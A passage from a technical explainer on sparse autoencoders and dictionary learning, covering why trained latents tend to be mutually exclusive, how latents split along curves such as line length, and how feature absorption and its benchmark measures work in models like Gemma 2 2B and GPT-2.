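A group of latents may be mutually exclusive because of the autoencoder's loss and not because of the network. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out what latents must look like once training has minimised the loss. The result covers dictionary learning, an idealised version of the autoencoder that keeps the decoder, reconstruction error and L1 penalty but has no encoder. Each token gets the non-negative latent values that give the lowest loss. In this setting, no optimal dictionary contains a latent that fires only when some other latent fires. Training can remove such a pair in several ways, and the most common ones leave latents that never fire together.

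### A small trade between two latents

The argument considers a tiny change to the dictionary that leaves every reconstruction as it was. If the change lowers the penalty, the dictionary was not at an optimum. Take two latents, A and B, with decoder directions a and b of length one, and a tiny number ε:

1. Add a little of A's direction to B's, so that b becomes b + εa.
2. To compensate, lower A's value on every token by ε times B's value.
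3. Step 2 makes A negative wherever A was off and B fires, which the autoencoder does not allow. So raise A by the same amount on every token, just enough to bring its lowest value back to zero, and subtract the matching constant from the decoder's offset.

The reconstruction has not changed, but the penalty has. Write mean(B) for B's average value over all tokens, and peak(B) for B's highest value on the tokens where A is off. Lowering A saves ε mean(B). B's new direction has a length of about 1 + ε cos(a, b), and shrinking it back to one raises B's values in proportion, which costs ε cos(a, b) mean(B). Raising A everywhere costs ε peak(B). At an optimum the costs must be at least as large as the saving, so

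1 − cos(a, b) ≤ peak(B) / mean(B)

The left side ranges from 0, when the two directions coincide, to 2, when they are opposite. The condition must hold for every ordered pair, because A and B play different roles in the trade. The reverse trade also gives a lower limit, but that limit matters only for two latents that are never both off.

Some hypothetical cases show what the condition rules out. In each, B has the same value whenever it fires, so the ratio is 1 divided by B's firing rate, unless B fires only when A does.

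| B's relation to A | B's firing rate | peak(B) / mean(B) | Cosines that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of A | 1% | 100 | Any |
| Exclusive with A | 1% | 100 | Any |
| Exclusive with A, and very common | 60% | 1.67 | −0.67 or higher |
| Parent of A | 4% | 25 | Any |
| Child of A | 1% | 0 | Only 1 |

Only the child latent fails outright. A "labrador" latent that fires only where the "dog" latent fires has a peak of zero on tokens where "dog" is off. To pass, the two directions would have to coincide, and the dictionary would then have two copies of one latent. If they don't coincide, step 3 adds nothing to the penalty, and every repetition of the trade lowers it. The "dog" latent's value on labradors keeps falling, and the "labrador" direction takes in more of the "dog" direction, until the "dog" latent no longer fires on labradors. This is absorption, and the next section covers the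 evidence for it in real autoencoders.

The table also shows that two latents can sometimes fire together and still meet the condition. Independent latents meet it as easily as exclusive ones, because each reaches its highest value on some tokens where the other is off. Dorrell tested the condition by training two-latent dictionaries on synthetic data with two known sources. The latents mixed the sources only where, according to the condition, separate latents would be unstable.

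### Several values of one variable

Exclusive latents pass easily in pairs, but a whole group of them has to meet a tighter condition. Suppose a variable such as language has several values, each with its own latent, and value j occurs on a share qⱼ of tokens. Now make the trade between one latent, k, and all the others at once. Since at most one of the others fires on any token, a single small rise in k's value covers all of them. The savings add up but the cost of the rise does not. The condition for latent k is therefore a sum over all the other values:

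q₁(1 − cos(dₖ, d₁)) + q₂(1 − cos(dₖ, d₂)) + … ≤ 1

This condition applies if the variable is sometimes off, meaning that none of its values is present on some tokens. If the variable is always on, the reverse trade also matters, and the sum must equal exactly 1.

Take five languages at 18% of tokens each, with the other 10% in no language, such as tables of numbers. Compare them with five languages at 20% each, where some language is always present:

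| Arrangement of the decoder directions | Cosine with the other four | Sum at 18% each (must be at most 1) | Sum at 20% each (must equal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Regular simplex | −1/4 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One direction opposite to the other four | −1 | 1.44 | 1.60 |

When the variable is sometimes off, the perpendicular and simplex arrangements are both stable, and only the extreme arrangement is unstable. When the variable is always on, the simplex is stable, but perpendicular directions are not. Dorrell proves the result for perpendicular directions but does not work out the simplex in the always-on case. The figure of 1.00 comes from putting a cosine of −1/4 into the formula.

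As the previous section noted, perpendicular directions of equal length form a regular simplex once their average is subtracted. If the network stores the five languages this way and one of them is present on every token, the decoder's offset can hold the average, and each latent only has to add the difference between its language's direction and that average. This difference is about 0.89 times as long as the original direction (the square root of 4/5), so the penalty falls by about 11% and the reconstruction is just as good. A regular simplex among the decoder directions of a complete exclusive group may therefore come from the offset alone.

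The condition hardly constrains rare variables. If each weekday name occurs on 0.01% of tokens, the sum cannot exceed 0.0012 even if every direction is opposite. Weekday latents could point anywhere without violating the condition, so it cannot explain their arrangement.

### A check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the two-latent condition on a public autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on the layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small. The test text was 512 passages from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the autoencoder. Dropping the first token of each passage left 65,024 tokens. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

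A pair passes this test very easily because the test depends on the child's highest value where the parent is off, which a single token can set. Suppose a child fires on 0.5% of tokens with a typical value of 1, so its mean is 0.005. If it fires just once without its parent, at a value of 0.01, the ratio is 2 and the pair passes regardless of the two latents' directions. A latent that fired 325 times with its parent and once, faintly, without it would not count as a child.

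This limits what we can conclude from the 14 million passes. English is full of strict hierarchies, and a dictionary with one clean latent for each general property and each special case would probably contain some nested pairs. Their absence among the common latents could mean that training removed them, or that weak, noisy firings break up nesting that is otherwise nearly complete. Independent latents also pass, so we can't use the check to estimate how many latents exclude each other.

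The group version of the test was stricter but covered fewer latents. Dorrell took the 25 latents that came closest to failing the pairwise test and tested each against a group of up to 100 others. None failed on OpenWebText. Failure is possible, since the same autoencoder fails the test on text unlike its training data, as a later section describes.

A dictionary that fails this test is not at an optimum for the text in question. One that passes may still not be at an optimum, because the trade is only one kind of change and others, such as reviving a dead latent, might lower the loss. Passing is also no evidence that the latents match the network's features.

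The derivation assumes that each token gets its ideal latent values. A real encoder has to calculate them with one linear score and one cutoff per latent. It can reach the ideal values when the decoder directions are all perpendicular, but 24,576 directions cannot all be perpendicular in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

The largest gap is that Dorrell's argument relies on an L1 penalty. Under JumpReLU, lowering "dog" a little on labradors does not reduce the penalty, because both latents still fire. The penalty falls only when "dog" stops firing there altogether, which removes one firing latent per labrador token. Under TopK, silencing "dog" frees one of the k places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere. So training these autoencoders probably also favours latents that do not fire together, but the benefit comes all at once when a latent stops firing, and Dorrell's argument about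 tiny changes does not show this.

### How one latent splits into several

The condition rules out having one latent for a general property and another for a special case that never occurs without it. A narrow dictionary cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the special case. Dorrell derives a companion condition for features that have no latent of their own. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, then at an optimum the "dog" direction must lean towards the network's labrador direction, and so blend the two, even if the network stores them at right angles.

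A wider dictionary can split the general latent into specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on all kinds of base64 text. In a dictionary of about 4,000, three latents covered it: one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. If the general latent had remained, the digit latent would have fired only where the general one did, and the pair would have failed the condition. The digit and letter latents are mutually exclusive, so they meet it.

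Bricken and colleagues also traced the split between letters and digits to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A researcher who interpreted the two latents as values of a "kind of base64" variable would be reading a lot into an accident of tokenization.

Absorption leads to exclusion in a similar way. Dorrell describes it as splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". Instead of one latent for each breed, the dictionary has latents for a few breeds and a "dog" latent that fires only on all other dogs. In both splitting and absorption, the autoencoder replaces a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories.

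The absence of a strict hierarchy in a dictionary does not show that the network lacks one, because an optimal dictionary could not contain a strict hierarchy even if the network stored "base64" and "digit" as separate directions and added them together. Some splits may still reflect the network. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics, and thought it likely that the model does represent some of these combinations. A model that added a "the" direction to a "physics" direction would raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A direction for the combination would let it predict physics nouns more precisely. Firing counts cannot show whether a split comes from the autoencoder's training or from the network, since the latents exclude each other either way.

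### One latent for every direction

Splitting continues even after the dictionary has one latent for each feature. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions fire on a token with values 3 and 4. Their contributions add up to a vector of length 5, so one latent pointing along that vector could replace both with a value of 5. This lowers the penalty on that token from 7 to 5 and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If there are latents to spare, the same replacement works wherever two latents with different directions fire together.

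In the limit, this gives the dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues described, in which only one latent fires on each token. Dorrell calculates that this dictionary needs one latent for each ray from the decoder's offset that contains an activation vector. Vectors on the same ray can share a latent because they differ only in their distance from the offset. Vectors within a distance λ of the offset need no latent, since the penalty would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

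In a small experiment with two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. The offset settled where the arms meet, close to the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the data). The theory predicts that the offset will be exactly at the geometric median when the penalty is very small.

In a language model, almost every token has its own mixture of properties, so its vector has its own direction instead of lying on one of four arms. A wider dictionary can therefore keep lowering the loss by making finer distinctions. The loss does not show the width at which the latents match the network's features. Beyond that width, latents can be mutually exclusive even when the underlying features occur together, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes.

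Real encoders should slow this process down. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the middle one is a sum of positive multiples of the outer two, so any linear score that is positive on the middle direction is also positive on at least one of the others. A cutoff can still separate the directions if all the vectors have similar lengths. If the lengths vary widely, a long vector in a neighbouring direction can score higher than a short one in the latent's own direction, and the latents fire together.

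### Continuous quantities cut into ranges

The same limit applies to quantities that vary smoothly, such as a date, a temperature or a position on a page. The network may store such a quantity as a curve. A wide dictionary can assign a latent to each stretch of the curve, as the previous section suggested for the circle of weekdays, but the boundaries between those latents come from the dictionary.

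Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct a circle, two for each axis, since latents cannot be negative. But autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents reached a slightly lower loss by spreading the latents around the circle, each firing on its own arc. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

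When a dictionary exactly reconstructs every point on a circle of radius one, the latent values on a point add up to 1.27 on average with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight, and 1.006 with 24. The lowest possible total is 1, for a latent that points straight at the data, so most of the possible reduction comes from going from four latents to eight. In these exact solutions, two neighbouring latents fire on nearly every point, and only latents further apart exclude each other.

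This saving uses latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary that divides its latents among many features. The most common feature is a curve whose loss falls slowly as it receives more latents. In one simulation with 100 million latents, the dictionary found only 3 million features, because most of the other latents went to the curve. A wide dictionary could therefore contain a very large group of mutually exclusive latents that all represent a single quantity.

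Whether this happens in practice depends on how much a feature's strength varies. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre range from 0.5 to 2, the gain stopped at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. The likely reason is the encoder problem described above. A cutoff low enough to admit a point at distance 0.5 straight ahead of a latent also admits points at distance 2 up to 75 degrees to either side, so the latent can't be confined to a narrow arc. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case and leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

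They also looked for signs of crowding in Google's public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Many latents packed along one curve would have nearly identical decoder directions, but few latents had a neighbour that close. Some dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, each of these neighbours never fired over more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters. This is evidence against very fine division, at least in these dictionaries, but the search would not detect a curve divided into ten wide ranges.

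*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a curve of that kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break lines in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In a dictionary of 10 million latents covering several layers, ten latents responded to this count. One fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider as the count rose.

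For most counts, two of the ten latents were active, so the full set is not an exclusive group. But latents for distant ranges exclude each other, and every third one would probably form an exclusive group with gaps. A researcher who saw only that group might conclude that the model sorts lines into a few length classes.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The relative strengths of the two active latents give a position between their ranges, and the ten latents together reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks at the latents' directions. Moving the activation along the curve to a different count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses the count itself.

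The most direct evidence on how often real dictionaries cut curves into exclusive pieces comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish three ways in which latents can cover a curve:

| Name | Which latents fire along the curve | Exclusion within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few everywhere | None |
| Shattering | Different ones on each stretch, with almost no overlap | Strong |
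| Dilution | Many, with partly overlapping stretches | Mixed |

One study trained five types of autoencoder, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK versions, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined quantities such as years, weekdays, colours and temperatures. The usual outcome was dilution, in which reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the curve has dimensions, and the latents fired on overlapping stretches of it.

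Such a group can be hard to interpret, as the latents for years show. Most of the autoencoders had latents for the last digit, each firing on one year in ten, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1980s would both fire on 1987. Each family might be close to an exclusive group, but latents from different families can fire together, and neither family matches the single curve along which the network represents years. For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point near the curve by its strongest latent and found a separate region for each day. This suggests selectivity but does not prove exclusion, since weaker latents for other days could fire in the same region.

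To find such groups without knowing the quantity in advance, they fitted an Ising model, a formula that physicists first used for magnets, to the pattern of which latents fire:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

Here sᵢ is +1 when latent i fires and −1 when it does not. The h terms account for each latent's firing rate, and each J measures how strongly two latents attract or repel each other after accounting for the other latents. Latents that shatter a curve have strongly negative J values.

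Unlike the phi coefficient, J does not shrink towards zero when exclusive latents are rare. For two latents on their own, it is a quarter of the logarithm of

(both fire × neither fires) / (only the first fires × only the second fires)

where each entry is a share of tokens. This goes to minus infinity when the overlap is zero, however rare the latents are. The drawback is that pairs with no overlap by chance get the same extreme value, so the sample sizes needed for raw counts apply here too.

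Bhalla and colleagues grouped the latents of a BatchTopK autoencoder by the absolute value of J. The groups included temperature, colour and political leaning, which they had already studied, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. For three known quantities, J separated the right latents from the wrong ones much more cleanly than the cosine similarity of their decoder directions did, although the comparison used only three latents per quantity. They still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the values of J.

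## Absorption: general latents that go silent on their own special cases

One autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where another of the autoencoder's latents, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this case and named the phenomenon absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The decoder direction of the "short" latent already contains some of the "starts with S" direction, so the autoencoder can rebuild the activation vector without firing the general latent.

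"Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the word "short" always starts with S. Training tends to replace nested pairs of latents like this one with mutually exclusive ones, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### The S in "short"

The general latent might be silent on "short" because Gemma doesn't represent the word's first letter in the usual way, in which case its silence would be correct. To check this, Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of "short". They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space best separating words that start with S from other words.

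The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero lowered the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent did. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it. So Gemma does use an S signal at "short", but the autoencoder carries that signal in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

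### A toy model with four features

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from four known features. The features were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The researchers then trained an autoencoder on 100 million of these vectors, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

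When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each, and both encoder and decoder matched the true directions. The researchers then changed one condition, so that feature 1 occurred only where feature 0 did. It still occurred on 5% of inputs. The autoencoder now learned this:

| Latent | When it fires | What its decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | Feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | Feature 0 |
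| Child's | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 and feature 1 together |
| The other two | Feature 2 or feature 3 is present | The same feature |

The parent's decoder direction is still correct, so a researcher who looked only at decoder directions would think the autoencoder had recovered feature 0. But the parent's encoder row has acquired a negative component along feature 1, which cancels the score from feature 0 when feature 1 is present. The two independent features were unchanged, which suggests that the hierarchy is the cause.

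### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | u − δv | u |
| Child's latent | v | v + δu |

On an input with only the parent, x = u, the latents take the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On an input with both, x = u + v, they take the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

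(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This reconstruction is also exact for every δ. But the latent values on such an input add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as δ rises and is lowest at full absorption. This reduction applies to every input that contains the child.

The proof leaves out one complication. The child's decoder direction, v + δu, is longer than one, while autoencoders usually hold every decoder direction at length one to close the loophole described in the first section. Shrinking the direction to length one raises the child's value from 1 to √(1 + δ²), and the sum becomes

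1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion stands, but the saving is smaller. On a token where both features have strength 1, the costs are:

| Degree of absorption | Latents firing (L0) | Sum of latent values (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 2 | 1.62 |
| Full (δ = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

The last figure is √2, the length of u + v.

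How much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty depends on the strengths of the two features. If the parent has strength s and the child t, the penalty falls from s + t to √(s² + t²), so a weak parent adds almost nothing to the merged penalty when the child is strong. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, which implies that the rest of its direction is about eight times as strong as the S part. If the S part has strength 1, the penalty is 9.27 with separate latents and 8.33 with the merged latent. Absorption thus removes about 94% of the penalty that the S latent would have added at that word.

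Absorption also occurs in autoencoders without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on twelve features, with an average of two latents firing per input. The parent feature occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs. An average input contained 2.14 features, so representing each with its own latent would take slightly more than the two latents available. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the average input needs only 1.9 latents. The trained autoencoder showed a clear absorption pattern.

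### How absorption reverses a correlation

Suppose that a parent feature occurs on 10% of tokens and a child on 2%, always with the parent. In a million tokens, the counts before and after full absorption are:

| | Both | Parent only | Child only | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the network | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 900,000 | +0.43 |
| Latents after full absorption | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 900,000 | −0.04 |

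For the features, the joint rate is 2%, and phi is

(0.02 − 0.10 × 0.02) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ +0.43

For the latents, the firing rates are 8% and 2% and the joint rate is zero, which gives

−0.08 × 0.02 / √(0.08 × 0.92 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ −0.04

The second value is the lowest that phi can reach at these firing rates, even though it is close to zero. The features are strongly positively correlated, but their latents never fire together.

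The checks from the measurement section do not catch this. If the two latents were independent, they would overlap on about 1,600 tokens in a million, so zero overlap is overwhelming evidence against chance, even after correcting for comparisons across every pair in a large dictionary. More data would only strengthen the result, because the latents do exclude each other.

The pair also meets the stricter condition of completeness. On every token where the parent feature is present, as determined independently of the latents, exactly one of the two latents fires, as with the values of a categorical variable. If the parent were "dog" and the child "labrador", anyone could recognize the hierarchy from the labels, but the labels of less familiar features would not reveal it.

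### Partial absorption

In the toy model, every feature had a fixed strength. Chanin and colleagues repeated it with some variation in the parent's strength, and the parent's latent no longer went fully silent. They give these examples:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
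| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent has one fixed direction, so it always adds the parent and the child in the same proportion. At a value of 1.27, it supplies 1 unit of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent supplies the rest of the parent, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.9. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because its value is never negative. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern partial absorption.

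When absorption is partial, the measured relationship between the latents depends on the cutoff for firing. In the earlier example, the parent is present on 10% of tokens and the child on 2%. If the parent's latent fires weakly on every token with the child, counting every value above zero gives a phi of +0.43, while a cutoff that removes the weak values as noise gives −0.04. Clarke and colleagues had good reasons to use such a cutoff on GPT-2 Small, but it can make partial absorption look like exclusion.

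Hierarchies with exceptions also lead to partial absorption. In another experiment, the child (feature 1) occurred with its parent (feature 0) on 95% of the child's inputs and alone on the other 5%. When both features were present, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 and the child's 1.05, so the child's latent had taken over about a third of the parent. The child's latent also added a small amount of the parent when the parent was absent, which limits the benefit of absorption. The two latents still fired together on most inputs with the child, so counting how often they fire together would correctly show a positive correlation.

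The parent's latent can also go fully silent on some of the child's tokens and fire normally on others. In the example with rates of 10% and 2%, the correlation between the latents turns negative only once the parent's latent is silent on about 92% of the child's tokens. A pair with 80% absorption would still be positively correlated, although its phi would be far below the true value.

### Many children and chains of parents

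Absorption can silence a general "starts with S" latent on a word only if another latent responds specifically to that word. No dictionary has a latent for every English word that begins with S, so the general latent still fires on most of them. Karvonen and colleagues describe a typical case as a latent that fires on 95% of S words and fails on an arbitrary 5%. The exceptions look arbitrary because they depend on which words happen to have their own latents.

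Each absorbing child excludes the parent's latent, and the children exclude one another because a token cannot be two words at once. Together they form an exclusive group with one very common member, the parent, and many rare ones. The group covers all S words, and the parent's latent means "a word that starts with S and has no latent of its own", a property that is only meaningful relative to this dictionary.

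Hierarchies can also have several levels. Suppose that "animal" occurs on 10% of tokens, "dog" on 4% and "labrador" on 1%, each only where the more general feature is present. Let the network represent the three as perpendicular directions of strength 1:

| Token | Share of tokens | Cost with separate latents (L1) | Cost after full absorption (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal other than a dog | 6% | 1 | 1 |
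| Dog other than a labrador | 3% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Labrador | 1% | 3 | 1.73 |

After absorption, the "dog" latent contains "animal", and the "labrador" latent contains both. At most one of the three fires on any token, so the three nested features now look like one variable with three values. The average number of firing latents drops by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10 per token, and the average L1 penalty by about a fifth.

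Absorption can also stop partway up a hierarchy of concepts. If the "labrador" latent contained "dog" but not "animal", the "animal" latent would keep firing on all dogs while the "dog" and "labrador" latents excluded each other. A researcher who treated "animal" as the domain would then find that "dog" and "labrador" looked like mutually exclusive kinds of animal.

The literature does not use the word consistently. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply "absorption" to the opposite outcome, in which one parent latent replaces the latents of its children. They consider a family such as fruit, whose children share a parent direction, and compare the costs when n children are present at once. One latent per child costs λn and leaves no error. A single parent latent costs λ, plus an error of α² for each child, where α is the size of the part that belongs to the child alone. The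 parent latent is cheaper when

λ > α² n / (n − 1)

With α² at 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. For a single child, the right-hand side is infinite, so the parent latent alone never has the lower cost. This case applies to categorical variables, which take only one value at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, each child's latent contains the parent's direction, so the lower-cost outcome in this case is absorption in the sense used here. On synthetic data, an exact comparison of costs agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings they tried. TopK autoencoders trained on such data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Their tests on a real model, Pythia-160M, compare decoder directions within families of nouns, so they give little information about which latents go silent.

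### First-letter experiments on real models

Toy models show that absorption can happen. Measuring how often it happens in real dictionaries requires a parent feature whose presence on every token is indisputable. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which is easy to check and which Gemma 2 2B can usually name. They used single-token words to test every autoencoder with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that Google had released for this model's residual stream.

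For each letter, they compared a linear probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the autoencoders matched the probes. Very sparse autoencoders tended to have letter latents that were nearly always right when they fired but missed many words. Those with a high L0 tended to have letter latents that caught most of the words but also fired on many wrong ones. The "starts with S" latent from the opening example has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect detector and both missed words and false alarms lower the score.

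Some missed words have an innocent explanation. In one dictionary, the letter L has two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Either latent alone misses many L words, but together they cover the letter well. This is splitting, and the researchers did not want to count it as absorption. Their measure has four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the latent that best predicts the letter, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
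2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the right letter would fall if each latent were zero. The preference is the score of the right letter minus the average score of the others.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

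The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It rose as dictionaries got wider and L0 got lower. It showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. In all, they tested hundreds of autoencoders and found absorption in every one.

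Chanin and colleagues regard their rates as underestimates. The measure excludes words on which a main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so changing a latent at the word no longer affects the answer. They chose the thresholds by inspecting cases by hand, but report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results.

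### A measure that includes partial absorption

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure and dropped the step of zeroing latents. It asks instead how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. A latent with value z and decoder direction d contributes z(d · p), where p is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Let M be the total contribution of the letter's main latents and A the total of the other latents with positive contributions. The score for a word is

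score = A / (A + M)

It applies when the probe classifies the word correctly and M is smaller than x · p, the amount of the probe's direction in the activation vector. Otherwise the score is 0. The benchmark averages the scores over all the words that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus this average, so that higher numbers are better.

Suppose the activation vector at "short" contains 10 units of the S direction, the main latent supplies 2, and two other latents supply 3 each. The score is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. The 2024 measure would count no absorption here because the main latent fires. The new measure also works at every layer.

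These gains come with a looser definition. With the default settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts towards A, however small its cosine with the probe, and latents with negative contributions are ignored. In a dictionary where many latents fire on each token, some will have a small positive cosine with the probe by chance, so the score can be above zero without any hierarchy.

On Gemma 2 2B, the main trends matched those from 2024. Absorption fell as L0 rose, and it grew with dictionary width in every design that Karvonen and colleagues tested. It grew only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders, which a later section describes. Google's dictionaries, with up to a million latents, also showed more absorption at larger widths.

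### How far to trust the rates

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives rates for layer 7 of GPT-2 from dictionaries of 24,576 latents. It applies the first-letter test and extends it to ten families of related concepts with 4 to 16 members each. "Full" absorption means that all the main latents are off and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. "Mean" absorption also counts partial and shared cases. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

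| Test | Autoencoder | Measure | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | TopK | Mean | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters | TopK | Full | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| First letters | BatchTopK | Mean | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| First letters | BatchTopK | Full | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Concept families | TopK | Mean | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Concept families | TopK | Full | 27.1% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
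| Concept families | BatchTopK | Mean | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Concept families | BatchTopK | Full | 30.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% |

The figures for concept families matter most for the study of categories, because a search for categorical variables looks for families with a handful of members. On 20% to 30% of the tokens in such families, the latents that should indicate the family were completely silent and another latent fired in their place. The study introduces a competing method, in which small groups of latents fire as a unit, so its researchers had an interest in finding high rates for ordinary autoencoders. Some rates also varied a lot between training runs, and the 52.7% for TopK has a standard deviation of 18 points.

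In GPT-2, the mean absorption rates for first letters rise with L0, the opposite of the trend in Gemma. The thresholds are one possible reason. For mean absorption, the GPT-2 study counts at most three absorbing latents, which need a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe and a combined contribution of at least 40%. Full absorption requires a cosine of only 0.025, so the full rate can exceed the mean rate. The model may also matter, since Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma 2 2B and suggested that small models represent properties such as spelling less robustly. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best on absorption in SAEBench but the worst on first letters in GPT-2 at an L0 of 120 or 240.

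*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench, raises more general doubts about the benchmarks. Chanin, who was also first author on the absorption study, repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the known correct answers on synthetic data. Two of the tests, which measure how cleanly latents separate concepts, failed badly. One of them gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Most of the other tests could not reliably distinguish between similar autoencoders.

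The audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality, so its noise is unknown. The measure may be noisy, because it starts by using a sparse probe to pick out a letter's best latents, and the audit found that sparse probing with a single latent is fairly noisy. Two single runs of that test must differ by about 0.035 in accuracy for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.012 for probes that use five latents. The absorption measure could be checked against ground truth on *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic test set containing 128 trees of parent and child features whose true firing is recorded.

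The evidence that absorption exists comes from cases such as "short", where researchers identified the absorbing latent and changed the model's behaviour by removing the absorbed direction, so it does not depend on these rates. Small differences in rate between two autoencoders are much less reliable, especially across studies with different thresholds.

### Is absorption an efficient code?

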